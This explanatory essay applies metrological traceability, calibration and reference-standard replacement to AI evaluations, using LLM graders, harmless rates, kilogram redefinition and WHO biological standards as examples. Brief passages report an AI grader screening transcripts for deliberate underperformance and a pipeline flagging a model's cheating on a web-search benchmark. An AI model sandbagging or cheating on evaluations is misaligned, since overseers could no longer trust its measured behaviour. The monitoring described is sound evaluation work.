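# Metrological traceability and instrument recalibration as a model for AI evaluation tooling

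## AI evaluations as measurements

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out how an AI system behaves. An evaluator gives the system a set of questions or tasks, scores the responses and reports a number. Other people use that number to compare one model with another, or this year's model with last year's. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with such comparisons for lengths, masses and blood tests. Its rules cover what a number refers to, how wrong it could be, and how to tie it to a reference that stays the same while instruments wear out and laboratories replace them.

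People in both fields want to carry those rules over. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with five co-authors from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, treats metrology as the foundation for interpreting any measurement result, including one about an AI system. Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology complain in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. A newer difficulty is that AI models now do much of the scoring, and developers keep replacing those models, so results from last year and today may be on different scales even if the tested system is the same.

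### One safety test from prompt to safety case

Some AI evaluations test whether a chatbot helps with requests it should refuse. Evaluators write prompts that ask for things the developer's usage policy forbids. They send these to the system through a harness, which consists of the software, prompts and settings they use to run and score it. The harness determines, among other things, how long the model may reason before it answers and what happens when no answer arrives.

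Each answer then goes to a grader, an AI model that scores or classifies the outputs of the system under test. The literature often calls it an "LLM (large language model) judge". The grader receives the request, the answer and a grading prompt, which gives written instructions on what counts as harmful, and it labels the answer harmful or harmless. The evaluator counts the labels and reports a rate. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a rate of 98.76% harmless responses, plus or minus 0.29%, for Claude Opus 4.1 on single-turn tests, in which the model answers only one message.

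The rate can then serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who wants to open a chatbot to the public might cite the 98.76% to support one claim in the argument, that the chatbot seldom helps with forbidden requests. This assumes that the test prompts resemble what real users send and that the grader's definition of harm matches the policy's. If the developer set the acceptable rate a year ago, it also assumes that 98.76% means the same now as it would have then.

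That last assumption is fragile, because several parts of the test can change while the system under test does not. Evaluators replace the grader with a newer version, which *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes as changing the instrument. The grading prompt can change too. In one experiment, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the grader model and its 0–4 scale fixed and changed only the prompt's wording. The stricter version told the grader to give the top mark only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two adjacent ones. A log that recorded only the grader's name would show no difference between the two runs.

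Harness changes are easier to overlook. In that same experiment, a content filter stopped the grader from scoring 3 of 1,498 answers, and under the researchers' rule those three kept their earlier scores. This had little effect there, but it could matter in a safety test, because a filter is most likely to block harmful answers. Three answers in 1,498 come to 0.2 percentage points, compared with a total failure rate of 1.24% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 records a larger shift. Seventeen days after publication, the company lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 74.72% to 74.01%. An improved pipeline for detecting cheating had flagged nine more of the model's existing answers, and Anthropic marked them wrong without running the evaluation again.

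Test items also change. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic extended its single-turn tests to more policy areas and updated a small subset of the prompts. These changes are reasonable because policies change and old prompts become outdated, but the later rate is measured on a different set of questions.

A system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator puts ahead of a conversation, can belong to the harness or to the system under test, depending on what the evaluators want to know. According to figures in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Opus 4.8 facilitated harm in 2.02% of single-turn harmful requests through the programming interface and 0.83% on claude.ai, the consumer website. For a later model, Anthropic attributes a similar improvement to the safety instructions in the website's system prompt.

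### The measurand, the instrument and two kinds of error

The international vocabulary of metrology, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". In practice, its specification must be detailed enough for somebody else to measure the same thing. The word "intended" matters because the quantity actually measured may be different. In JCGM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C. The rod is slightly longer at that temperature, and correcting for thermal expansion gives its length at 20 °C.

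For the safety test, the intended quantity might be the share of forbidden requests, from real users in any language, that the deployed chatbot helps with. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic measured the share of harmless responses to a set of English-language test prompts. There is no equivalent of a coefficient of expansion for converting one quantity into the other. Keller and colleagues describe the same gap in tests of ability, where developers claim mathematical reasoning but the benchmark measures accuracy at answering maths problems.

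JCGM defines a measuring instrument as a device used for making measurements, alone or with supplementary devices. In a safety test, the instrument is the grader, the grading prompt, the harness and the test items together, since the reading depends on all of them. Some metrologists might not call a harmful-or-harmless label a measurement. Bell (1999), in *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement*, written for the National Physical Laboratory, says that a measurement gives a number to a property, and that tests with yes-or-no results are often not measurements. The standard that Schwartz and colleagues quote allows either a number or a category. The rate of such labels over many answers is at least a number, and it can be wrong in the same two ways as a reading from a tape measure.

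Suppose a carpenter measures a shelf that is exactly 2 metres long with an old cloth tape that has stretched by 1%. The marks now stand too far apart, so the tape reads about 1.98 metres. The readings also scatter by a few millimetres, because the carpenter never holds the tape or lines up the eye in quite the same way twice. The scatter is random error, which varies unpredictably from one reading to the next and, JCGM notes, is generally assumed to average out to zero. The missing 2 centimetres are systematic error, or bias, which stays constant or varies predictably. For each reading $x_i$,

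$$x_i = L + b + e_i$$

where $L$ is the true length, $b$ is the bias and $e_i$ is the random error of that reading. The mean of $n$ readings is $L + b + \bar{e}$. If the readings are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ (a measure of how far a typical reading lies from the average), then the standard deviation of $\bar{e}$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma$ at 4 millimetres, ten readings bring it down to 1.3 millimetres and a hundred to 0.4. The bias $b$ has no $n$ under it. After a hundred readings the carpenter has a mean of 1.980 metres that looks good to within a millimetre, and it is still 20 millimetres short. The US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, in *Types of Measurement Error*, gives researchers the same warning about questionnaires on diet: repeat measures do not reduce this kind of error.

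A grader can have a consistent error, like a stretched measuring tape. If 2% of a system's answers are harmful, and the grader misses 40% of those but never flags a harmless one, the reported harmless rate will settle at 98.8%, when the true rate is 98%. Grading a million answers instead of ten thousand makes the reported rate more precise but doesn't correct it. If the evaluators then switch to a grader that misses only 10% of harmful answers, the reported rate drops to 98.2%, and the system looks less safe than it did last month even though it hasn't changed.

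The published margins give little protection against systematic error. Anthropic splits the Claude Opus 4.1 figure into 98.45% (± 0.46%) with standard thinking and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking. If the errors in the two rates are treated as independent, their average has a margin of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.46^2 + 0.36^2} \approx 0.29$, which matches the overall margin in the card. The margin therefore behaves like random error and shrinks as answers accumulate. An error common to both modes, such as a consistent blind spot in the grading, would not shrink, and the margin would not reveal it.

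JCGM adds that one can correct for a known systematic error. To find out how much the tape has stretched, the carpenter has to compare it with a ruler that has itself been checked against a better one. Metrologists call a result traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of such calibrations links it to a reference.

### An early proposal to treat benchmarks as instruments

The proposal to apply metrology to AI predates the current graders. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) objected that researchers routinely compared two systems on a benchmark (a shared set of test items with reference answers) without asking whether the benchmark could detect small differences between them. They proposed that a benchmark, like an instrument, should come with specifications, including its precision (how closely repeated measurements agree) and its resolution (the smallest difference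 it can detect). They also held that changing the measurement procedure, such as by giving raters new guidelines, creates a new instrument.

Their worked example was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that researchers had used for years to test whether software can judge how similar two words are. At least 13 people had scored each pair from 0 to 10. A system's result was the rank correlation between its scores and the average human scores, where 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order.

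The precision was poor. The ratings of a pair had an average standard deviation of 1.7 points on that ten-point scale. Some raters gave the pair "precedent" and "antecedent" 9.5, and others gave it 0. To estimate the resolution, Welty and colleagues showed new raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more alike, or whether they were equally alike. The new answers agreed with the old scores 95% of the time only where the old scores differed by 1.8 points or more. Of the 61,425 differences between pairs in the set, 33,359 meet that threshold, which is 54%, although the paper says "less than half". For the rest, the order in the reference ranking may well be arbitrary.

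They also collected new ratings. The new averages correlated with the old ones at 0.87, but the ratings for some pairs changed a lot. The rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, presumably because of changes in the world since the original ratings. Four published methods for computing word similarity scored as follows against the original ratings and two re-runs.

| Ratings used | ESA | TSA | CLEAR | CLEAR+TSA |
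|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.739 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| First re-run | 0.643 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.748 |
| Second re-run | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.670 |

The best method's score on the second re-run was lower than the worst method's score on the original run. Re-running the instrument changed the scores by more than the gaps between neighbouring methods.

Welty and colleagues went further and concluded that WS353 cannot be used to distinguish the four methods. They correlated each method with each rater separately, compared the resulting sets of correlations, and found no significant difference between any two methods (p-values from 0.19 to 0.72). Their conclusion is probably too strong. The test seems to ignore that all four methods were compared with the same raters, which reduces its power, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The table is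 also evidence against their conclusion, since all three sets of ratings put the methods in the same order, which rater noise alone would seldom produce. A more cautious reading is that comparisons within one set of ratings were fairly reliable, but scores from different sets were not comparable at all. An evaluator who compares this year's harmless rate with last year's after changing the grader is, in effect, comparing scores from different sets.

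That work used people as its instrument. In one type of crowd-powered instrument it describes, crowd workers read a system's outputs and grade them directly. AI models have since taken over much of that job, largely because, as Schwartz and colleagues explain, other methods can analyse only some characteristics at scale. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from Anthropic's card for that model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher followed up the ones it flagged. Keller and colleagues list how to validate such graders as an open question.

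A carpenter can check a stretched tape measure against a good ruler, but the harmless rate has no such reference. It is not obvious what a chain from an evaluation result to a stable reference would consist of, or who would maintain the reference. The chain would also depend on a grader being like a tape measure, which is only partly true. A stretched tape is wrong by the same proportion every time, whereas a model trained to grade can be too lenient with one kind of answer and too harsh with another. At some point, it no longer resembles an instrument that anyone could calibrate.

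## How a calibration chain works

A carpenter's ruler has to be calibrated against a better ruler, and that ruler against a better one still, until the chain reaches a reference that everyone has agreed on. JCGM's vocabulary, which metrologists call the VIM, defines this chain exactly, and its current edition is the third, from 2012. A draft successor, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to a five-month ballot in April 2026.

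### What the definition requires

JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) calls metrological traceability a "property of a measurement result". A result is a value together with its uncertainty, such as 5.00 °C ± 0.07 °C, so neither a thermometer nor a laboratory can be traceable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted the VIM's definition as policy. *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, explains that policy and warns that calibrating an instrument, even at NIST, does not make its readings traceable. A freshly calibrated thermometer can still give a bad reading if someone holds the probe half out of the liquid.

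The result must also be one that "can be related to a reference", which may be a practical realisation of a unit, a measurement procedure or a physical standard. JCGM wants the specification to include when the reference was used in the chain, presumably because references can change.

A "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links a measurement result to its reference. Each standard in the chain gets its value from a calibration against the standard above it. If one standard lacks such a calibration, the results below it have no established relation to the reference. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025), a paper from New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory, points out that "documented" is an odd word in a scientific definition. It explains that the word is there because society relies on these measurements, so somebody has to be able to audit every stage.

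The definition ends with each calibration "contributing to the measurement uncertainty". A calibration cannot remove the uncertainty from the calibration above it, so uncertainty normally grows down the chain. This part of the definition dates from the second edition of 1993.

Many results need more than one chain. To give the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, a laboratory measures both its length and its temperature, and both values need a reference. JCGM asks only that the effort of tracing each input be in proportion to its effect on the result. Possolo and colleagues suggest that an input matters if changing it would alter the digits the laboratory reports. A temperature error of 0.07 °C changes the length of a one-metre steel rod by about 0.0008 millimetres, which a laboratory that reports to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre can ignore.

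The definition of metrological traceability does not limit the size of the uncertainty. A temperature measurement of 5 °C ± 5 °C can be traceable but useless for checking a refrigerator. JCGM states in a note that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is adequate for a given purpose or "that there is an absence of mistakes". For example, if an inspector writes 5.3 instead of 3.5, the error won't show up on any calibration certificate.

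People also use "traceability" for the recorded history of an item, which JCGM calls document, sample, instrument or material traceability. A thermometer's file may show who bought it, where it has been and who used it, but not how far its readings are from the true temperature. According to Possolo and colleagues, a NIST test report number is only an administrative label and does not prove metrological traceability. A log of which grader version scored which answers is also a history. It helps an evaluator find the affected results after the grader changes, but it does not show how the old and new versions' scores relate.

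Under NIST's policy, the provider of a measurement result must support the claim that it is traceable, and the user must judge whether the claim holds. NIST vouches only for results that it provides itself or through an official programme. For each link in the chain, the provider needs a clear definition of the property being measured, a full description of the measuring system, a value with its uncertainty and a specification of the reference. The provider also needs a programme of regular checks to show that the instrument and the reference were in order at the times relevant to the claim.

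### From a national standard to one reading

Suppose an inspector checks vaccine refrigerators with a platinum resistance thermometer, which measures temperature through the electrical resistance of a platinum wire. Once a year, a calibration laboratory compares this thermometer with a more accurate reference thermometer of its own. Every three years, the laboratory sends that reference to the national metrology institute. These intervals match the starting values for the two kinds of instrument in NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019), a guide for weights and measures laboratories.

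Each link in the chain adds some uncertainty. Metrologists express each contribution as a standard deviation, called a *standard uncertainty*, and list the contributions in an *uncertainty budget*. The figures in the inspector's budget below are invented but plausible.

| Link | Where the doubt comes from | Standard uncertainty (°C) | Share of squared total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standard | The institute's calibration of the laboratory's reference | 0.002 | 0.3% |
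| Laboratory reference | Drift of the reference since then | 0.005 | 1.9% |
| Working thermometer | Comparison with the reference in a stirred bath | 0.02 | 30.1% |
| Reading | Scatter and drift while the inspector uses it | 0.03 | 67.7% |

If the contributions are independent and each affects the result one for one, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$u_c = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots} = \sqrt{0.002^2 + 0.005^2 + 0.02^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.036\ \text{°C}$$

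The total is less than the sum of 0.057 °C because independent errors partly cancel. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this *combined* standard uncertainty covers only about two thirds of cases, so laboratories usually multiply it by a coverage factor $k$. With $k = 2$, the *expanded* uncertainty is about 0.07 °C, which covers roughly 95% of cases. The inspector reports 5.00 °C ± 0.07 °C.

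Squaring makes the largest entries dominate the combined uncertainty. Even if the first two links were perfect, it would still be 0.036 °C, so paying for a better reference would not help the inspector. Halving the last entry, perhaps by checking the thermometer more often, would reduce the total to 0.026 °C.

The formula fails when errors are not independent, and errors from a shared calibration are not. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* works this out for a balance. Suppose the balance has a constant offset $b$ and a random error $e$, so that for an object of mass $M$ it shows $x = M + b + e$. To find the offset, the laboratory weighs a standard. Its certificate gives the mass as $m_s$, but the true mass is $m_s - d$, where $d$ is the certificate's small and unknown error. The balance shows

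$$x_{cal} = m_s - d + b + e_{cal}$$

and the laboratory takes $x_{cal} - m_s$ as its estimate of the offset. Subtracting that estimate from a later reading gives

$$x - (x_{cal} - m_s) = M + d + e - e_{cal}$$

The offset $b$ is gone, but every later result now contains the certificate's error $d$ in full. Each also contains $e_{cal}$, the random error from the single weighing of the standard, which is now the same in every result.

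Now suppose the laboratory weighs two objects, A and B, on this balance and wants only the difference. Both results contain the same $d$ and the same $e_{cal}$, so these cancel:

$$(M_A + d + e_A - e_{cal}) - (M_B + d + e_B - e_{cal}) = M_A - M_B + e_A - e_B$$

If the laboratory recalibrates with the same standard between the two weighings, $d$ still cancels but the two calibration errors do not. If it also changes the standard, nothing from the calibrations cancels. Likewise, Welty and colleagues' comparisons of word-similarity methods were safer within one set of ratings than across sets. As the New Zealand paper notes, the cancellation depends on a very simple model in which the balance has only a constant offset. A balance with a stretched scale, like the carpenter's tape, would also give the wrong difference.

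*Metrological Traceability* (2025), a preprint with the same title as the NIST document, objects to the image of a chain. The links of a real chain all hold at once, whereas a calibration records an instrument's behaviour on one day, after which the instrument ages and is moved around. The preprint instead compares the process to a relay race in which the baton may be damaged along the way. It also criticises the VIM's wording for suggesting that only calibrations contribute to the uncertainty. The refrigerator budget supports this criticism, since two thirds of the squared total uncertainty arises after the last calibration. NIST's demand for regular checks covers that period, but on the preprint's interpretation, ISO 9001 requires only calibrated equipment. More than 800,000 organisations hold certificates to this quality-management standard.

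### Calibration, adjustment and verification

JCGM defines calibration as an operation in two steps. First, the laboratory puts the inspector's thermometer and its own reference in the same bath and records both readings. When the reference shows 5.00 °C, the inspector's thermometer might show 5.02 °C. The laboratory repeats this at other temperatures and states the uncertainty of each comparison. Second, it uses these pairs of readings to make a rule for converting a reading into a result, such as "subtract 0.02 °C". In everyday speech, calibrating a thermometer means making it read correctly, but neither of these steps adjusts the thermometer, so it still shows 5.02 °C at 5.00 °C.

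Altering the instrument is called *adjustment*. The laboratory might change an offset in the electronics so that the display shows 5.00 °C. According to JCGM, calibration has to come first, because the error must be known before it can be removed. The instrument must usually be recalibrated afterwards, since the old rule for correcting its readings no longer applies. An inspector who kept subtracting 0.02 °C from an adjusted thermometer's readings would get results 0.02 °C too low.

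*Verification* gives a yes-or-no result. JCGM defines it as providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, and adds that one should take the uncertainty into account where applicable. The uncertainty matters if, for example, the inspector's specification allows an error of up to 0.05 °C either way and a thermometer reads 0.02 °C high. The first three lines of the budget combine to 0.021 °C, or about 0.04 °C expanded, so although the measured error is within the limit, the true error could be as large as 0.06 °C. A cautious laboratory would either make a better comparison or pass only thermometers with a smaller measured error.

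A laboratory that adjusts an instrument should record its readings before and after. NIST's *Recommended Calibration Interval* (2010) calls these "as submitted" and "post calibration" data, and many laboratories say "as found" and "as left". The as-left figures apply to future readings, while the as-found figures are the only direct evidence of how wrong the instrument had become while people were relying on it. If a technician records a thermometer's readings only after adjusting it, the certificate shows a thermometer in good order, but no one can tell whether last month's readings were accurate.

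### How often to recalibrate

No single recalibration interval suits every instrument. NIST sets no general interval and bases the choice on the accuracy customers need, contracts and regulations, the instrument's stability, and its surroundings. For the first interval, an article in IEEE Instrumentation & Measurement (2023) adds the manufacturer's advice, the expected severity of use, and any adjustment of the instrument. Later intervals should depend on the instrument's own record.

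Suppose the inspector's thermometer has had three yearly calibrations, with as-found errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 °C, each measured from the previous correction. At that average drift of about 0.017 °C a year, it would reach its limit of 0.05 °C in three years. Waiting that long would be rash because each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.04 °C, so the true drift could well be twice as fast and reach the limit in a year and a half. The record might justify extending the interval from 12 months to 15. More frequent checks in an ice bath, where the thermometer should always read 0 °C, would give the inspector many more data points and a better estimate of the drift.

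The NIST weights and measures guide sets the reliability target for a calibration interval by how much the component contributes to a measurement's uncertainty. For a component that contributes more than 25%, the target is 99%, which in calibration practice means a 99% chance that the instrument is still within tolerance when its next calibration is due. For components between 1% and 25%, the target is 95%. If one counts contributions as shares of the squared total uncertainty, the laboratory's reference thermometer, at 1.9%, has the 95% target, while the inspector's own thermometer has to meet the 99% target.

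A laboratory can hardly demonstrate 99% reliability from a single instrument's calibrations. Using only pass/fail results, it would need about 300 consecutive passes to do so with 95% confidence. Laboratories can also use the size of the drift, which is more informative than a pass, and NIST allows them to pool data from similar instruments. Pooling assumes that the instruments are alike, and an instrument that has been dropped no longer meets that assumption.

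Some laboratories set recalibration intervals with a "staircase" rule, lengthening the interval by a step after each good calibration and shortening it after a bad one. NIST does not accept "as needed" as a schedule on its own. Its guide lists lack of funding, loss of competent staff and poor tracking of due dates among the inadequate reasons for changing an interval. It also limits intervals to ten years for weights and measures laboratories, unless an exceptional analysis of the laboratory's data supports a longer one.

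### Looking back after a failed calibration

At its fourth yearly calibration, the inspector's thermometer reads 0.15 °C too high. That is 0.10 °C beyond its tolerance of 0.05 °C, and the calibration's uncertainty of 0.04 °C is too small to account for the excess. The inspector has used the thermometer all year to certify refrigerators and now has to carry out a *look-back*, a review of the results already issued.

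The error may have arisen on the way to the laboratory, so under the checklist from Possolo and colleagues, the owner tests an instrument before shipping it and again after its return. Using the old calibration values both times reveals any change. If the thermometer read correctly in an ice bath on the morning it left, the courier probably damaged it and the year's certificates remain valid. Without such a test, the inspector has to assume that the error was there before shipping.

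How many past results are in doubt depends on how the thermometer went wrong. If it drifted steadily to an error of 0.15 °C over twelve months, it would have passed the 0.05 °C limit after four, and the first four months of results would be safe. But it had never moved by more than 0.02 °C in the three previous years, so a sudden change, perhaps from a knock, fits its history better. That change could have happened on any day since the last good calibration, so all twelve months of results are in doubt unless another record narrows the period. If the thermometer passed an ice-bath check at the end of the ninth month, only the last three months remain in doubt. However, the check tests the thermometer only at 0 °C and would miss a fault that appears at higher temperatures. Under the NIST checklist, the user tests the instrument just before and just after each important measurement, so a failure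 puts only one measurement in doubt.

Most results from the doubtful period will probably still hold, because the error is too small to have changed the decision. Vaccine refrigerators commonly have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. The inspector allows for the thermometer's stated uncertainty of 0.07 °C and passes only those that read between 2.07 and 7.93 °C. The thermometer read up to 0.15 °C too high, with a remaining uncertainty of about 0.04 °C, so a refrigerator may have been about 0.19 °C colder than its reading. One that read 5.00 °C was at 4.81 °C or above, still within the range, but one that read 2.10 °C may have been at 1.91 °C, cold enough to put the vaccines at risk. The inspector therefore has to recall or repeat the passes with readings below 2.19 °C. Some failures also need rechecking, because a refrigerator that read up to 8.19 °C may have been within the upper limit.

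A wider uncertainty for the whole doubtful period reflects what the inspector knows better than subtracting 0.15 °C from every reading. Subtraction is simpler, but it works only if the thermometer had the full error throughout, which the inspector doesn't know. Readings from before the fault had almost no error, and the correction would give them one of 0.15 °C.

A comparison between two refrigerators can be accurate even when the individual temperature readings are wrong. If the inspector measured both on the same afternoon and the thermometer was off by the same amount each time, the error cancels. The error may not cancel when the inspector compares a refrigerator's reading with one from the year before, because the thermometer may have drifted in between. A refrigerator whose temperature has not changed may then appear to have warmed by 0.15 °C.

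## Reference standards and how they are replaced

The refrigerator inspector's chain ended at a national metrology institute. For temperature, the institute can get its values from the kelvin, a unit that anyone with suitable equipment can produce from a constant of nature. Many quantities that hospitals measure every day have no such unit. Their reference may be a written procedure or a stock of freeze-dried material that can run out. Whoever replaces the stock has to carry its value over to the new material without shifting the measurement scale.

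### What can stand at the top of a chain

The International System of Units (SI) now defines its units through constants. The kilogram, for example, depends on the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics that the SI sets to an exact value. A constant can't wear out, but determining a mass from it still requires an experiment, and such experiments give slightly different results.

Chemists often start from a *certified reference material*, a substance with a certified value and a stated uncertainty. For a blood-glucose test, an institute would certify the purity of a batch of glucose, dissolve a weighed amount in a solvent and use the solution to calibrate a very accurate reference procedure. It would then use that procedure to assign a value to pooled human plasma. The maker of a hospital analyser calibrates its own procedures with the plasma, then uses them to assign values to the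 calibrators it sells to hospitals. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) points out that the quantity laboratories measure often changes along the way. One step may use a mass spectrometer, and the next an enzyme reaction that changes how much light the sample absorbs.

Some quantities exist only relative to a procedure. To measure Rockwell C hardness, a technician presses a diamond cone into a piece of steel with a light load, then a heavy one, then the light one again, and measures how much deeper the cone has ended up. If that depth is $h$, the hardness is

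$$\text{HRC} = 100 - \frac{h}{0.002\ \text{mm}}$$

so 0.08 millimetres gives a hardness of 60. A laboratory can trace the loads and the depth to SI units. But a steel ball or a heavier load would give a different number, and neither number would be wrong. JCGM's vocabulary classes Rockwell C hardness as an ordinal quantity, which means that 60 is harder than 30 but not twice as hard. A harmless rate that depends on one grader and one grading prompt has more in common with a hardness number than with a mass.

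Enzyme activity in blood also depends on the procedure. Laboratories measure how fast the enzyme drives a reaction, which varies with the temperature and the other chemicals present. Theodorsson therefore treats the reference procedure as part of the quantity's definition. The result still has an SI unit, the katal (one mole per second), so a quantity with an SI unit can depend on the method used to measure it.

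Finally, the reference can be a biological preparation. Around the turn of the twentieth century, according to *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases*, producers in France made diphtheria antitoxin in horses, but an attempt in England yielded a product that didn't work. Paul Ehrlich proposed setting aside a standard antitoxin and measuring later batches in units defined by it. The World Health Organization (WHO) now does the same for vaccines, hormones and clotting factors. According to WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards*, several laboratories test a candidate preparation by a range of methods, and an expert committee may then assign it a value in International Units (IU). An IU is the activity in a stated fraction of an ampoule and, according to JCGM's entry on *reference material*, is outside any system of units.

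### Clinical tests that do not reach SI units

The international standard ISO 17511:2020 sets out how makers of medical tests should establish traceability. According to the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM, 2021), results should be traceable to the SI whenever possible, and the standard offers alternatives where they can't be. Theodorsson describes six calibration hierarchies, which differ in what is available at the top.

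| Top of the calibration hierarchy | Reaches SI units? |
|---|---|
| Pure reference substance and a reference procedure | Yes |
| Reference procedure that itself defines the quantity | Yes |
| Reference procedure calibrated with one particular substance | Yes |
| Agreed international calibrator, with a protocol for assigning its value | No |
| International harmonisation protocol | No |
| Manufacturer's own reference material | No |

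Enzyme activities belong in the second row. The third row covers large molecules that the procedure detects only by a characteristic piece, such as a protein fragment. WHO preparations with International Units usually belong in the fourth row.

The 2020 edition added a harmonisation protocol for making different manufacturers' analysers agree when there is no reference to calibrate them against. The participants measure the same set of materials on all their systems, and the protocol assigns each material a value in an arbitrary unit. Each manufacturer then works out a conversion that brings its own system into line with those values. A patient who changes hospitals gets a comparable result, even though the true concentration remains unknown.

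When the highest reference in a traceability chain is a manufacturer's own material, results are comparable only within that manufacturer's products. Maintaining even this comparability takes work, because the material runs out. Theodorsson mentions that manufacturers often make the material from a panel of patient samples and use part of the first panel to assign values to the next.

### From a metal cylinder to the Planck constant

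From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it at Sèvres, near Paris. Its mass was one kilogram by definition, so no measurement could show that it had changed. BIPM could only compare it with copies of the same alloy every few decades and see whether the differences in mass had changed.

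By the third such comparison, in 1988–1992, the copies had gained an average of roughly 50 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) relative to the prototype over a century. The changes varied widely between copies. Between 1889 and 1984, the American copy No. 20 gained 17 µg relative to the prototype, while No. 4 lost 31 µg. Wikipedia's *Prototype mass drifts*, which graphs the results of the third comparison, gives a loss of 665 µg for No. 39. These figures can't show whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter, and they would not reveal a change that affected all the cylinders equally.

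BIPM took the prototype out again in 2014 to prepare for the new definition. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that cleaning and washing removed 16.8 µg from it, far more than the 0.4 µg scatter of repeated weighings. Because the official definition included a cleaning procedure, even the kilogram was slightly method-defined. The prototype's differences from its six official copies had changed by an average of only 1 µg since the previous comparison, so the earlier trend had not continued.

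The working standards BIPM used for everyday calibrations were in worse condition. All of them had lost mass since the third comparison, and a customer's weight calibrated shortly before the check would have been assigned a value about 35 µg too high. The prototype was the reference for the whole world, but BIPM used it so rarely that an error in its working standards could grow for two decades.

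On 20 May 2019, the fixed value of the Planck constant replaced the cylinder. One way to get from the constant to a mass is the Kibble balance, in which a coil hangs in a magnetic field. In the first step, an electric current $I$ through the coil produces a force that holds up the mass $m$:

$$mg = BLI$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $B$ is the strength of the field and $L$ is the length of the wire. $BL$ is hard to measure directly, so in the second step the operators move the coil through the field at speed $v$ and measure the voltage $U = BLv$ this creates. Combining the two equations eliminates $BL$:

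$$m = \frac{UI}{gv}$$

One method uses electrical quantum standards, which relate voltage and current to the Planck constant. The other adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

In principle any national institute can now produce its own kilogram, but BIPM gives uncertainties of a few tens of micrograms for the methods of doing so, far more than the scatter in comparing two kilogram cylinders. If every institute used its own result, certificates from different countries could disagree more than they did under the old definition. The institutes therefore use a common *consensus value*, which they update after each round of comparisons.

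*CCM.M-K8.2024 Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) reports the latest round, in which ten participants determined the masses of one-kilogram standards with their own experiments and sent the standards to BIPM. BIPM compared them with each other and with working standards traceable to the old prototype. Those working standards connect the new scale to the old one. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026) gives the new value, in force since 1 March 2026, as 12 µg below the prototype-based scale and 5 µg below the previous consensus value. A laboratory whose 2018 certificate lists its weight as 100 µg above one kilogram should now use 88 µg.

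The consensus value has a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, four times the latest change of 5 µg. The results also vary from round to round. BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2021* reports that the 2021 comparison alone gave a value 15.2 µg below the old scale. Some of the 5 µg change may therefore be noise. The institutes can accept that because they all make the same change on the same date, so their certificates remain consistent with one another.

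### When a biological standard runs out

Laboratories use up biological standards, so WHO has to replace them regularly. At its April 2026 meeting, WHO's expert committee established 12 new or replacement standards and reagents, according to NIBSC's *New standards established at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting* (2026). NIBSC is the British institute that supplies most of them.

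One recent replacement was for thromboplastin, a reagent that makes blood plasma clot. Laboratories use it to monitor patients on anticoagulants such as warfarin, by timing how long a patient's plasma takes to clot. Some thromboplastins are more sensitive than others, so laboratories convert the time to a common scale, the international normalised ratio (INR):

$$\text{INR} = \left(\frac{PT}{MNPT}\right)^{ISI}$$

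$PT$ is the patient's clotting time, $MNPT$ is the mean for healthy people, and $ISI$, the international sensitivity index, is the reagent's calibration constant. If healthy plasma clots in 11.2 seconds and a patient's in 30, a reagent with an ISI of 1.08 gives an INR of 2.9. Doctors aim for 2 to 3 in most patients.

With stocks of the fifth standard running low, van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026), in *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization*, standard, calibrated a sixth against it. Eight operators, two in each of four laboratories, tilted tubes by hand and timed the clots with both reagents. Each tested plasma from 20 healthy people and 60 patients over ten days. The researchers then plotted the logarithms of the times with the old standard against those with the new one, and fitted a line with slope $b$, from which

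$$ISI_{new} = b \times ISI_{old}$$

Multiplying the old standard's International Sensitivity Index (ISI) of 1.11 by the average slope of 0.974 gives the new standard an ISI of 1.08. WHO accepted the 23,278 ampoules of material, which the researchers expect to last at least 20 years.

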